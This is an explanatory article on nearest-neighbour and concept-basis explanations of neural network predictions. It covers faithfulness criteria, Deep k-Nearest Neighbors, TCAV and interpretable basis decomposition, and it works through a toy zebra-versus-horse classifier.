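# Nearest-neighbour and concept-basis explanations of neural network predictions

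## What does each kind of explanation claim about a prediction?

People use both nearest-neighbour and concept-basis explanations to explain why a neural network made a particular prediction. Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra". A nearest-neighbour explanation consists of the few training photographs whose internal representations are closest to that of the new one. A concept-basis explanation divides the network's score for "zebra" among properties that a person can name, such as stripes or a horse-shaped body. The two explanations answer rather different questions, and a reader who mistakes one for the other can come away with a false idea of how the network works.

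### What a trained classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input (a photograph, a patient's record, a sentence) to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds constants called biases and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The output of one layer is the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many labelled examples to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The weights and biases stay fixed after training.

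The numbers that a layer puts out for an input are its activations. The full list of them, read as a vector, is the input's representation at that layer. A representation with 512 activations is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so it makes sense to ask how far apart two inputs lie. The last layer of a typical classifier turns the final representation h(x) of an input x into one raw score per class, the logit:

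logit = w · h(x) + b

Here w holds the class's weights, one per activation, and b is its bias. Another formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. However complex the earlier operations are, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus the bias, and concept-basis explanations depend on this.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951, classifies without any trained weights. It stores the labelled examples, measures the distance from a new input to each of them, and returns the most common label among the k closest. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, as the stored data grow without limit, the rule with k = 1 errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. The rule is attractive for explanation because the labels of the k closest examples determine the prediction,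 so anyone shown those examples can see where it came from.

### Explaining a network by cases

Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence that solves new problems by retrieving and adapting old ones, typically using nearest-neighbour search to find them. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) date the first proposals to combine it with neural networks to 1989, and the first systems that did so for explanation to 1999, when two groups independently had the idea. In South Korea, Shin and Park used a network to make predictions and a nearest-neighbour search over the same data to find examples to accompany them. To make the search reflect the network, they weighted each input feature by its effect on the network's output. One way they measured this effect was to set a feature to zero and average the size of the resulting change in the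 prediction over the training set.

Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, used a trained model to measure the distance between cases. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. To explain the prediction for one patient, they took the activations of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), computed the straight-line distance to the activations of every training patient, and returned the closest. They measured distance in the hidden layer because two patients with quite different charts can be neighbours there if the network maps them to nearly the same point. Distance between raw inputs gives more information about the data than about the model, a point that Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, take from earlier work by Hanawa and colleagues. According to Keane and Kenny,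 the 1999 paper proposed the method without detailed results or user trials.

In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) gave an early and confident argument for explaining predictions with past cases rather than a simplified description of the model. Explainers at the time often fitted a decision tree or a set of rules to imitate an opaque model, but a tree that imitated the model well was too large to read. A past case stays equally simple however complicated the model is, and nobody disputes that it happened. They concluded that cases avoid the trade-off between readability and accuracy.

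That conclusion is hasty, because a past patient's connection with the present prediction can be disputed even when the patient's record can't. Nugent and Cunningham partly concede this. They warn that a novice may miss why a retrieved case is relevant, and they choose cases using a linear model fitted to the network's outputs around the query. That linear model is an approximation, so the explanation can still be inaccurate.

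However, similar cases can help justify a prediction. Keane and Kenny repeat a distinction from the older literature between transparency, or how a system reached its answer, and justification, or why the answer is a good one. If ten similar patients died, a doctor has some reason to take a high-risk prediction seriously. Those deaths are evidence about the patient, even if they reveal nothing about how the network computed its prediction.

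### Two claims and three questions

Stated as a claim, a nearest-neighbour explanation comes to "the model treats this input like these examples". A concept-basis explanation comes to "the model's score is the sum of these properties". The trouble with the first is the word "treats", which leaves room for at least three questions:

- Which training examples does the model represent similarly to this input?
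- Which training examples shaped the model, during training, so that it gives this output?
- What does the model compute from this input?

Measuring distances shows whether a model represents two examples similarly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is unusually careful to claim no more than this. It defines retrieval as a report of similarity "in the model's own geometry" and disclaims any causal reading. This limited claim holds by construction, provided that the representations used for the search come from the same part of the model that feeds the prediction.

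The counterfactual question about training is whether the output would be different if the developers had left out a given example and retrained the network. Retraining for every example takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the answer, for instance with an influence function, which approximates how the loss on a test input would change if a training example had less weight or none. A training example can be similar to the query without having much influence on the output. For example, if the training set holds two near-identical copies of a photograph, both may be close neighbours of the query, but removing either one might change almost nothing because the other remains.

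*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term data attribution for this effect of training data on a model's behaviour. It also discusses attributing outputs to input features and to components of the model, such as single neurons. All three kinds of attribution assign scores for influence on an output. A distance between two representations does not, on its face, measure such influence.

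An ordinary network computes a prediction from the input and its fixed weights, without looking up its training examples. Concept-basis explanations describe this computation directly. They rewrite the representation as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual, which is the part those vectors leave out. Concept vectors are directions in representation space taken to stand for human-readable properties, and the set of them is the concept basis. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the representation's entries plus a bias, it can be split into a contribution from each concept, a contribution from the residual, and the bias.

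A concept-basis explanation makes two claims. The first is that the concepts' contributions add up to the logit, which anyone with the weights can check by arithmetic. The second is that the direction labelled "stripes" tracks stripes and not, for example, shadows from a fence. This is an empirical question that the arithmetic can't settle. The sum also starts at the chosen layer, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced a high value for stripes.

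### Faithfulness, soundness and completeness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show how far the two can diverge, they invent a text classifier that comes with a heat map of "important" words. The map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking maps, distrust the silly ones and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect how the classifier works.

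So better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful. People's opinions of the explanation do not show this either, since anyone able to judge whether it matched the model would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg have in mind cases such as a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In such cases, a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

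Nearest-neighbour explanations can fail in the same way, though less obviously. If the query and its neighbour are both red and round, as in an example from Poché and colleagues, a viewer may suppose that colour matters when the model responds to shape. The neighbour is a real training example and really is close to the query, but the viewer still draws a false conclusion because the explanation doesn't say why the two are similar.

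In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) divide an explanation's accuracy into soundness and completeness, terms from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each component of the explanation truthfully describes the underlying system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. They varied the two separately in explanations of a music recommender, which picked artists from the 15 listeners whose tastes were closest to a participant's, then picked songs with a committee of 100 decision trees. Showing only 5 of the 15 listeners made an explanation less complete, while describing a single tree with a single feature instead of the committee made it less sound. Showing the neighbours was sound here because the recommender did use them to choose artists.

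An ordinary network does not compare an input with individual training cases when it makes a prediction, and Dodge (2022), in *Position*, bases his argument against case-based explanation on this fact. He argues that such explanations are sound for only a few classifiers, including k-nearest neighbours, and that elsewhere they presuppose a structure the classifier lacks. In an earlier study by Dodge and others, explanations told people how many individuals in the training data shared all of a defendant's recorded features, and what share of them had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of these matches had the label that the model predicted, so the explanation was evidence against the prediction. With two classes, a majority vote among the same matches could not have produced this mismatch.

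How damaging this is depends on the claim that accompanies the examples. For an ordinary network, the claim "The model predicted this because these similar cases had this label" is unsound. The claim "The model represents these cases similarly" can be sound, but it is very incomplete because it omits how the representation turns into a score. A concept-basis explanation is unsound if a concept vector does not match its name, and incomplete if it leaves out a residual that contributes to the score.

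The two kinds also differ in how easily they can be tested. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates explanations that yield their own prediction, which can be compared with the model's, from explanations that select examples. A concept decomposition yields a number to compare with the logit, but a set of neighbours yields nothing comparable until someone adds a rule, such as a majority vote. The rule turns the neighbours into a surrogate, a simpler model built from the explanation and meant to reproduce the network's output. Even a surrogate that always agrees with the network may compute its output differently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of agreement assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

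No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that two standard tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper examines explanations that score input features or select a few of them. The sufficiency test keeps only the selected words and checks whether the model's confidence holds up. The comprehensiveness test deletes those words and checks whether confidence drops. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "delightful", and either is enough for a positive rating. An explanation that selects only "superb" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. The paper traces such conflicts to choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, including what the explanation claims about the model. Its analysis does not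 cover retrieved examples or concepts, but the point about claims seems to apply there too. The claim that neighbours are similar to the input needs a different test from the claim that they caused the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg would also rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will usually find one.

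### A toy classifier

Take a classifier that separates zebras from horses, small enough to work through by hand. Its final representation has only three coordinates, and each has a clear meaning, which real networks seldom offer: stripes, horse-shaped body, and grass. With two classes, one score will do, the zebra logit minus the horse logit:

score = 3 × stripes + 1 × body + 0 × grass − 2.5

A score above zero means "zebra" and a score below zero means "horse". The earlier layers register how much grass is in the picture, but the last layer gives grass a weight of zero. The three axes serve as the concept basis, and they leave no residual. Distance is ordinary straight-line distance between representations. There are three training examples and one new photograph, the query:

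| Point | Stripes | Body | Grass | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | zebra |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | horse |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | zebra |
| Query | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | to be predicted |

The classifier labels all three training examples correctly. The query has the same stripes and body values as A, and almost the same grass value as B.

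## How is a prediction explained by its nearest training examples?

A nearest-neighbour explanation requires no change to the trained network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and run every training example through the network. Store each example's representation at that layer together with its label.
2. Choose a distance measure and k, the number of neighbours to show.
3. Run the query through the same network and take its representation at the same layer.
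4. Compute the distance from the query to every stored representation and keep the k smallest.
5. Show those k training examples beside the prediction, with their labels and distances.

The display should include the distances because even a strange query has a nearest neighbour. Poché and colleagues warn that where the training data are sparse, the closest example may still be far away, and a viewer can't tell that from the picture. They also point out that the network may predict different classes for the neighbour and the query. The neighbour's label usually comes from a person and won't reveal this, so it helps to show the network's prediction for the neighbour as well.

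Two distance measures are common. One is straight-line or Euclidean distance, where j runs over the activations:

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ = √( Σⱼ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′))² )

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between them:

cos(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) / ( ‖h(x)‖ × ‖h(x′)‖ )

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two activation vectors point the same way, and subtracting it from 1 gives a cosine distance. Cosine distance and Euclidean distance can disagree because cosine similarity ignores length. If every activation for one photograph is exactly twice that for another, their cosine distance is zero, but their Euclidean distance may be large.

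The network does not determine these choices. In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) criticise all existing methods for requiring someone to choose both the layer and the distance by hand. The vectors to compare must also be chosen. Kenny and Keane's COLE, as described by Poché and colleagues, compares saliency maps (scores for how much each input feature matters to the output), while *NObSP* (2026) retrieves examples with similar vectors of contributions to the predicted class.

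### The neighbours of the toy query

The toy network gives the query a score of 3 × 0.9 + 1.0 − 2.5 = 1.2, so it predicts "zebra". The query's representation is (0.9, 1.0, 1.9) and that of B, the horse, is (0.2, 1.0, 2.0). The distance between them is √(0.7² + 0² + 0.1²) = √0.50, or about 0.71. The same arithmetic for the two zebras gives:

| Training example | Label | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
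|---|---|---|---|
| B | horse | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| A | zebra | 1.70 | 0.69 |
| C | zebra | 1.81 | 0.63 |

With k = 1, the explanation for "zebra" is a picture of a horse, which is closest mainly because of its grass value. With k = 2, it is one horse and one zebra, so the vote is tied. With k = 3, it is one horse and two zebras, and a majority vote agrees with the network. The network's prediction is the same in all three cases, but the explanation users see seems to contradict it if the developer sets k to 1 and support it if the developer sets k to 3. Using cosine similarity instead doesn't change the order of the neighbours here.

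### Neighbours as weights on labels

*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) presents EBE-DNN, a method that turns the vote into weights on the training examples. Each of the k neighbours gets a weight of 1/k, and every other example gets zero. If zebra counts as 1 and horse as 0, the three toy neighbours give 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 for "zebra". The weights account exactly for the vote, but the vote is a surrogate's prediction and may differ from the network's.

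Dong and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. They trained it separately on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They classified each set's 10,000 test images by the neighbours' vote. They used cosine similarity to find the neighbours, and tried every layer with several values of k.

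The value of k had little effect on accuracy, but the choice of layer had a large effect. On the digit and clothing datasets, the middle layers did best, and the neighbours' vote was often more accurate than the network. On CIFAR-10, the vote roughly matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. A developer therefore can't assume that a deeper layer is better.

The choice of layer also changes which features the neighbours seem to share with the query. For one test picture of a blue car, the neighbours at the earliest layers shared its blue and white colouring. Around layers 7 to 14, they shared the shape of the bonnet, the headlights and the visible tyres. At layers 18 to 20, some of the lower-ranked neighbours had little in common with the query beyond being vehicles with wheels. Six of the ten neighbours at layer 14 were blue, and Dong and colleagues conclude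 that colour contributes to the classification but matters less than structure. That conclusion is a guess from looking at ten pictures, and recolouring the car and running the network again would test it much better.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) avoids choosing a layer by storing the training representations at every layer and retrieving k neighbours at each. It measures closeness by cosine similarity. Since early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, the method uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bucket so that the search compares the query with only a few candidates.

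The method then measures how well the neighbours support each possible label. For an input x and a candidate label j, the nonconformity α(x, j) is the number of neighbours, added up over all layers, whose label is not j. With five layers and k = 75, the score ranges from 0, when every neighbour has label j, to 375, when none does.

A raw count is hard to interpret, because 60 dissenting neighbours might be normal for one task and alarming for another. Papernot and McDaniel therefore set aside some labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the nonconformity of each with its true label. They compare the query's score with these:

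pⱼ(x) = share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the label with the largest p. That largest value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest is its confidence.

The toy case can serve as a one-layer version with k = 3. Two neighbours are labelled "zebra" and one is labelled "horse", so the nonconformity is 1 for "zebra" and 2 for "horse". Suppose ten calibration photographs have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Four of the ten are at least 1, so p is 0.4 for "zebra", and two are at least 2, so p is 0.2 for "horse". The method predicts "zebra" with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.8.

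The names are a little misleading, because confidence can be high even when the training data give the prediction little support. Suppose someone gives a digit classifier a picture of a letter, and the picture's neighbours are scattered over all ten digits. Every label then has a low p, so credibility is low, but confidence is high because the runner-up's p is also low. Low credibility is therefore the sign of an input unlike the training data. Neither number is the probability that the prediction is correct, although Papernot and McDaniel describe confidence in roughly those terms.

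Comparison with a calibration set comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of labels with a guaranteed error rate. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) sets out the guarantee. For an error rate of 10% and 750 calibration examples, the threshold is the 676th smallest nonconformity score in the calibration set, and the method keeps every label whose nonconformity score for the query does not exceed it. The resulting set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. The guarantee requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

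The guarantee holds for many nonconformity scores, which can disagree about a particular input. One score that Feng and colleagues propose is the rank of the first neighbour with the candidate label. In the toy case, this rank is 1 for "horse" and 2 for "zebra", so it favours "horse", whereas the count of neighbours with other labels favoured "zebra". The guarantee covers how often the set contains the true label, not whether the neighbours explain why the network made its prediction.

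### What credibility detects

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). They used k = 75 and calibration sets of 750 images, or 850 for the signs. Replacing the network's output with the neighbour-based prediction barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on signs.

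They then fed the networks images unlike anything in their training data, and compared average credibility with the average probability that the network itself gave to its top class:

| Network | Unfamiliar input | Credibility | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | letters A to J | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
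| House numbers | house numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower in every row, as hoped, but it measures something different from probability, so a credibility of 6% isn't directly comparable with a probability of 33%. The networks' own probabilities were nearly always above 80% on ordinary test images, so a drop to 33% is also a warning. Credibility, by contrast, varied widely on ordinary house numbers, some of which are hard to read. Averages for unfamiliar images alone don't show how well each number separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so they can't establish that credibility is the better detector.

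High credibility also helped to find questionable labels. Papernot and McDaniel searched the test sets for images where the method's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. In MNIST and the house numbers, they found images whose labels were clearly wrong or at least debatable, such as a handwritten 4 labelled 9. They found none among the traffic signs.

In their best-known example, Papernot and McDaniel examine why a standard image classifier labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", an error that earlier researchers had attributed to racial bias. They used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images from the "basketball" class. These showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images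 showed white tennis players on grass. They suggest that the ball, along with skin colour, contributed to the first prediction.

The cropping is better evidence for this than the neighbours, because it altered the input and the prediction changed. The neighbours helped identify what to crop, but they came only from the class the model predicted, so none of them could have been evidence against the prediction. The same restriction in the toy case would return the zebras A and C and leave out the horse.

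### Scoring words by neighbour support

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, apply Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to text, and use the neighbours to find out which words matter. A common way to score a word is to delete it and see how far the network's probability for its prediction falls. Neural networks are often overconfident, even on meaningless text, so Wallace and colleagues measure the fall in neighbour support instead:

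importance of word i = conformity(x) − conformity(x without word i)

Conformity here is the share of neighbours, across all layers, that belong to the predicted class. If 90% of a film review's neighbours are positive, and removing the word "shines" lowers that to 50%, then "shines" has an importance of 0.4. The neighbours' labels are the network's own predictions for the training examples, whereas Papernot and McDaniel used the dataset's labels.

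With k = 75 at each layer, neighbour-based classification stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original networks' accuracy on five standard text tasks. On a sixth, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), it scored 81.0%, compared with 81.2% for the original network. In film reviews averaging about 20 words, the new method highlighted fewer words per review (3.65) than deletion with ordinary probabilities (5.79) or a gradient-based method (5.32), which measures how steeply the output changes with each word.

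Wallace and colleagues count this as greater precision, partly because the older methods react to words out of context. One review calls an actor "terribly charismatic", and both older methods mark "terribly" as negative. To check whether this was general, they replaced "great" in positive reviews with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked each review's words from most negative to most positive. Over 66 such reviews, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with gradients, 1.68 with probabilities and 7.9 with neighbour support.

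The third result is closest to how a person reads the phrase, but that makes it plausible rather than faithful. The probability-based score is the change in the network's output when the word is deleted. If deleting "terribly" makes the network more confident that a review is positive, the word does count against the review in the network's output, even if it shouldn't. A method that hides this effect could hide a fault in the network.

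Neighbour support can also miss redundant evidence, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If a review expresses praise in four different ways, deleting any one of them barely changes the neighbours, so no word gets a high score.

The SNLI results are more persuasive because some of the dataset's faults are known. Each SNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses left annotation artefacts, which are patterns in their wording that give away the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" tend to appear in contradictions. Earlier work had listed the strongest of these spurious signals. Neighbour support ranked 14 of the 15 listed words as more important, on average, than deletion with probabilities did, and the two methods tied on "nobody",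 which both always ranked first. The average rank of "no" was 2.53 with neighbour support and 5.74 with probabilities. The list shows which words could give the label away, though a particular network may not have used all of them equally.

Wallace and colleagues report that they could not find neighbours that made sense to a person, either for the film reviews or for SNLI. The neighbours were useful as a statistic, but not as the kind of explanation that Caruana and colleagues had in mind.

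### Finding artefacts and wrong labels

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) got better results on SNLI in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*. They used BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained on large amounts of text before further training on the task. The difference in models may explain the better results, but neither paper tests this.

They take the last layer's representation of a special marker at the start of the text, which serves as a summary of the whole input. They rescale each activation by subtracting its average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation, so that activations with a wide range don't dominate the distance. Then they retrieve the k nearest examples by Euclidean distance, and closer neighbours get more weight:

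weight of neighbour i = exp(−dᵢ²/T) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/T)

The sum runs over the k neighbours, and T controls how sharply weight falls with distance. In the toy case, without the rescaling, T = 1 gives the horse 87% of the weight and T = 10 gives it 39%. Changing T from 1 to 10 therefore changes the three-neighbour vote from "horse" to "zebra", and users would probably never see this setting. Rajani and colleagues choose T and k using validation data kept separate from the training and test sets.

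Rajani and colleagues started from BERT's mistakes. In one, the premise describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet aren't touching the ground. The correct label is entailment, but BERT, trained on 1,666 SNLI examples, predicted contradiction. The four nearest training examples were all contradictions, and all mentioned the colours of people's clothes or belongings. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction. But the four neighbours had other things in command, such as describing people doing something and mentioning purple, so the idea needed checking. The researchers used LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, and it also gave the colour words high importance.

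They also examined a version of BERT trained on an enlarged dataset of 8,330 examples. To try to remove artefacts, crowdworkers had created new examples by changing existing ones as little as possible while reversing the answer. The new model got the jumping man right, but it now failed on a different example, whose neighbours were contradictions containing the word "not". These neighbours suggested that the enlargement had accidentally introduced a fault, and word counts and accuracy measurements confirmed it. The pattern "not" appeared in about 37% of the original training examples and about 60% of the enlarged set, and the model's accuracy on entailment examples with a negation was 10% lower after the enlargement.

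Rajani and colleagues also use the neighbours to make some of the predictions. When the network's top probability is at or below a threshold, their system uses the neighbours' weighted vote instead. The neighbours determine the output for these inputs, so presenting them as the reason is sound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense. The gains in accuracy were mostly small. The largest was from 44.4% to 47.9%, for RoBERTa on a dataset people wrote to fool earlier models, and in several other tests accuracy rose by half a percentage point or less.

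Finally, they used neighbours to look for wrong labels in the training data. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 examples, trained BERT, and compared its prediction for each validation example with the label of the single nearest training example. They marked the training example as suspect if the two differed. Of the suspects, 84% were mislabelled, and the search found 73% of all the wrong labels. The usual alternative, inspecting the training examples with the highest loss first, would have required going through about 65% of the training set to do equally well.

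This rule relies on the network being right when it disagrees with a neighbour's label. In the toy case, the network predicts "zebra" and the nearest training example, B, is labelled "horse", so the rule would mark B as suspect even though its label is correct. Label errors in real datasets are often rarer than one in ten, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of suspects that are false alarms like B.

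## How is a prediction split into contributions from concepts?

A concept-basis explanation starts from the same representation as a nearest-neighbour search, but combines it with the class's weights instead of measuring its distance from other examples. In symbols, the representation h is a weighted sum of concept vectors v₁, …, vₘ plus a residual r:

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ + r

The coefficient cᵢ is the amount of concept i in the input. A common way to find the coefficients is least squares, which makes the residual as short as possible. Substituting this sum for h in the formula for the logit, w · h + b, gives:

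logit = c₁(w · v₁) + c₂(w · v₂) + … + cₘ(w · vₘ) + w · r + b

The contribution of concept i is cᵢ(w · vᵢ), the amount of the concept times the weight that the class gives to its direction. The toy query has 0.9 of stripes, 1.0 of body and 1.9 of grass, so its score splits as follows:

| Term | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.9 | 3 | +2.7 |
| Body | 1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
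| Grass | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −2.5 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

Grass made horse B the query's nearest neighbour, but grass contributes nothing to the score. The same sum for B is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.9. The two scores differ by 2.1, and stripes account for the whole difference.

If the developer had no concept vector for stripes, the 2.7 would move to the residual. The total would still be 1.2, but most of the evidence for "zebra" would not be assigned to any named concept.

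In a classifier with many classes, a concept can add the same amount to every logit without changing which class is predicted. To explain why a network predicted "zebra" rather than "horse", it is better to split the difference between the two logits into contributions, as the toy score does, than to split the "zebra" logit alone.

### One score, many exact sums

The sum is exact for any set of vectors, even random ones, because the residual contains whatever they leave out. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) write a logit, apart from the bias, as the length of the class's weight vector times the component of the representation along that vector. This is an extreme case of an exact decomposition, with a single concept and no residual, but it is useless because it amounts to "the network predicted zebra because the picture was zebra-like".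 A decomposition is informative only if its concepts are easier to understand than the class.

The choice of basis also changes the contributions. Suppose the developer replaces the stripes vector with a "striped animal" vector, (1, 1, 0), which points equally along stripes and body. The query is then 0.9 of striped animal, 0.1 of body and 1.9 of grass. Striped animal contributes 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 3.6, and body contributes only 0.1.

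There is a second way to do the split, which is to write the class's weights w, rather than the representation, as a sum of concept vectors. With the new basis, w is 3 times striped animal minus 2 times body. Multiplying each part by the query gives 5.7 for striped animal and −2.0 for body:

| Basis | What is split | Stripes or striped animal | Body | Grass | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
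| Stripes, body, grass | either | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.2 |
| Striped animal, body, grass | representation | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.2 |
| Striped animal, body, grass | weights | 5.7 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.2 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct, but the body supports the prediction in two of them and counts against it in the third. The two ways of splitting always agree when the concept vectors are at right angles to each other. In real networks, the vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular.

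### Earlier layers

Developers often want concepts from earlier layers, because a network tends to merge the separate features of a class in layers closer to the output. But the steps between an earlier layer and the logit are not linear, so the substitution above doesn't work.

Suppose a later unit computes stripes + body − 1.5 and outputs zero if the result is negative. When stripes and body are both 1, it outputs 0.5. Removing either concept reduces the output to zero, so each seems to contribute the full 0.5, but these contributions add up to 1.0, more than the actual output. The output depends on both concepts together, so there is no obviously right way to split the 0.5 between them.

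When a network's later layers don't allow a prediction to be split into an exact sum of concept contributions, one option is to use the gradient, which treats those layers as linear for very small changes. Another is to vary the concepts and measure how the output changes. A third is to build a network whose later layers allow an exact sum.

### Concepts that people define

Much of the current work goes back to TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, and random pictures. Together these form a probe dataset, which need not overlap with the training data. The user runs both groups through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at a chosen layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular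 to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

TCAV then measures how the logit for a class changes when the representation moves slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇logit(h(x)) · v

Here ∇logit is the gradient, the list of rates at which the logit changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" means that for 90% of zebra images, moving the activations slightly in the stripes direction would raise the zebra logit.

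Neither S nor the TCAV score measures how much a concept contributed to a prediction. In the toy network, the gradient is (3, 1, 0) for every picture, so S for stripes is 3 even if the picture shows a plain brown horse. The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so stripes and body both score 1, although the weight on stripes is three times as large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a different measure could also use the size of S.

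Even a random set of pictures produces a concept vector, so a vector can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore typically train 500 vectors per concept, each against different random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, this test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" reports that the colour red mattered for "fire engine" and a "female" concept for "apron". Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to find that arms mattered for "dumbbell".

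Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against networks whose behaviour they could partly control. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed the results of this test. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different signals, though a caption and a cab are much easier to separate than stripes and the outline of a zebra.

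In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate that aneurysm with a more severe grade. This finding is consistent with the network's frequent error of grading mild cases too severely.

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) used concept vectors to explain a whole logit. They trained a linear classifier for each of 660 concepts, using about 30,000 images from Broden, a collection in which people had outlined objects and their parts. Each concept vector is the corresponding classifier's weight vector, rescaled to length 1.

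The method splits each class's weights, rather than the representation, into concepts. It adds one concept at a time, always the one that most reduces the residual. It keeps all coefficients positive, because people find it harder to interpret the absence of a concept. In the toy case with "striped animal", requiring positive coefficients rules out the −2 on body, so striped animal contributes 3.8 and the residual −0.1. *ELUDE* (2022), a later method, allows negative weights so that named attributes can account for more of the model.

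For one photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", the largest contributions were:

| Concept | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 21.0% |
| palm | 7.6% |
| tail | 6.6% |
| brush | 5.7% |
| sculpture | 5.2% |
| sheep | 4.5% |
| flower | 3.4% |
| residual | 46.0% |

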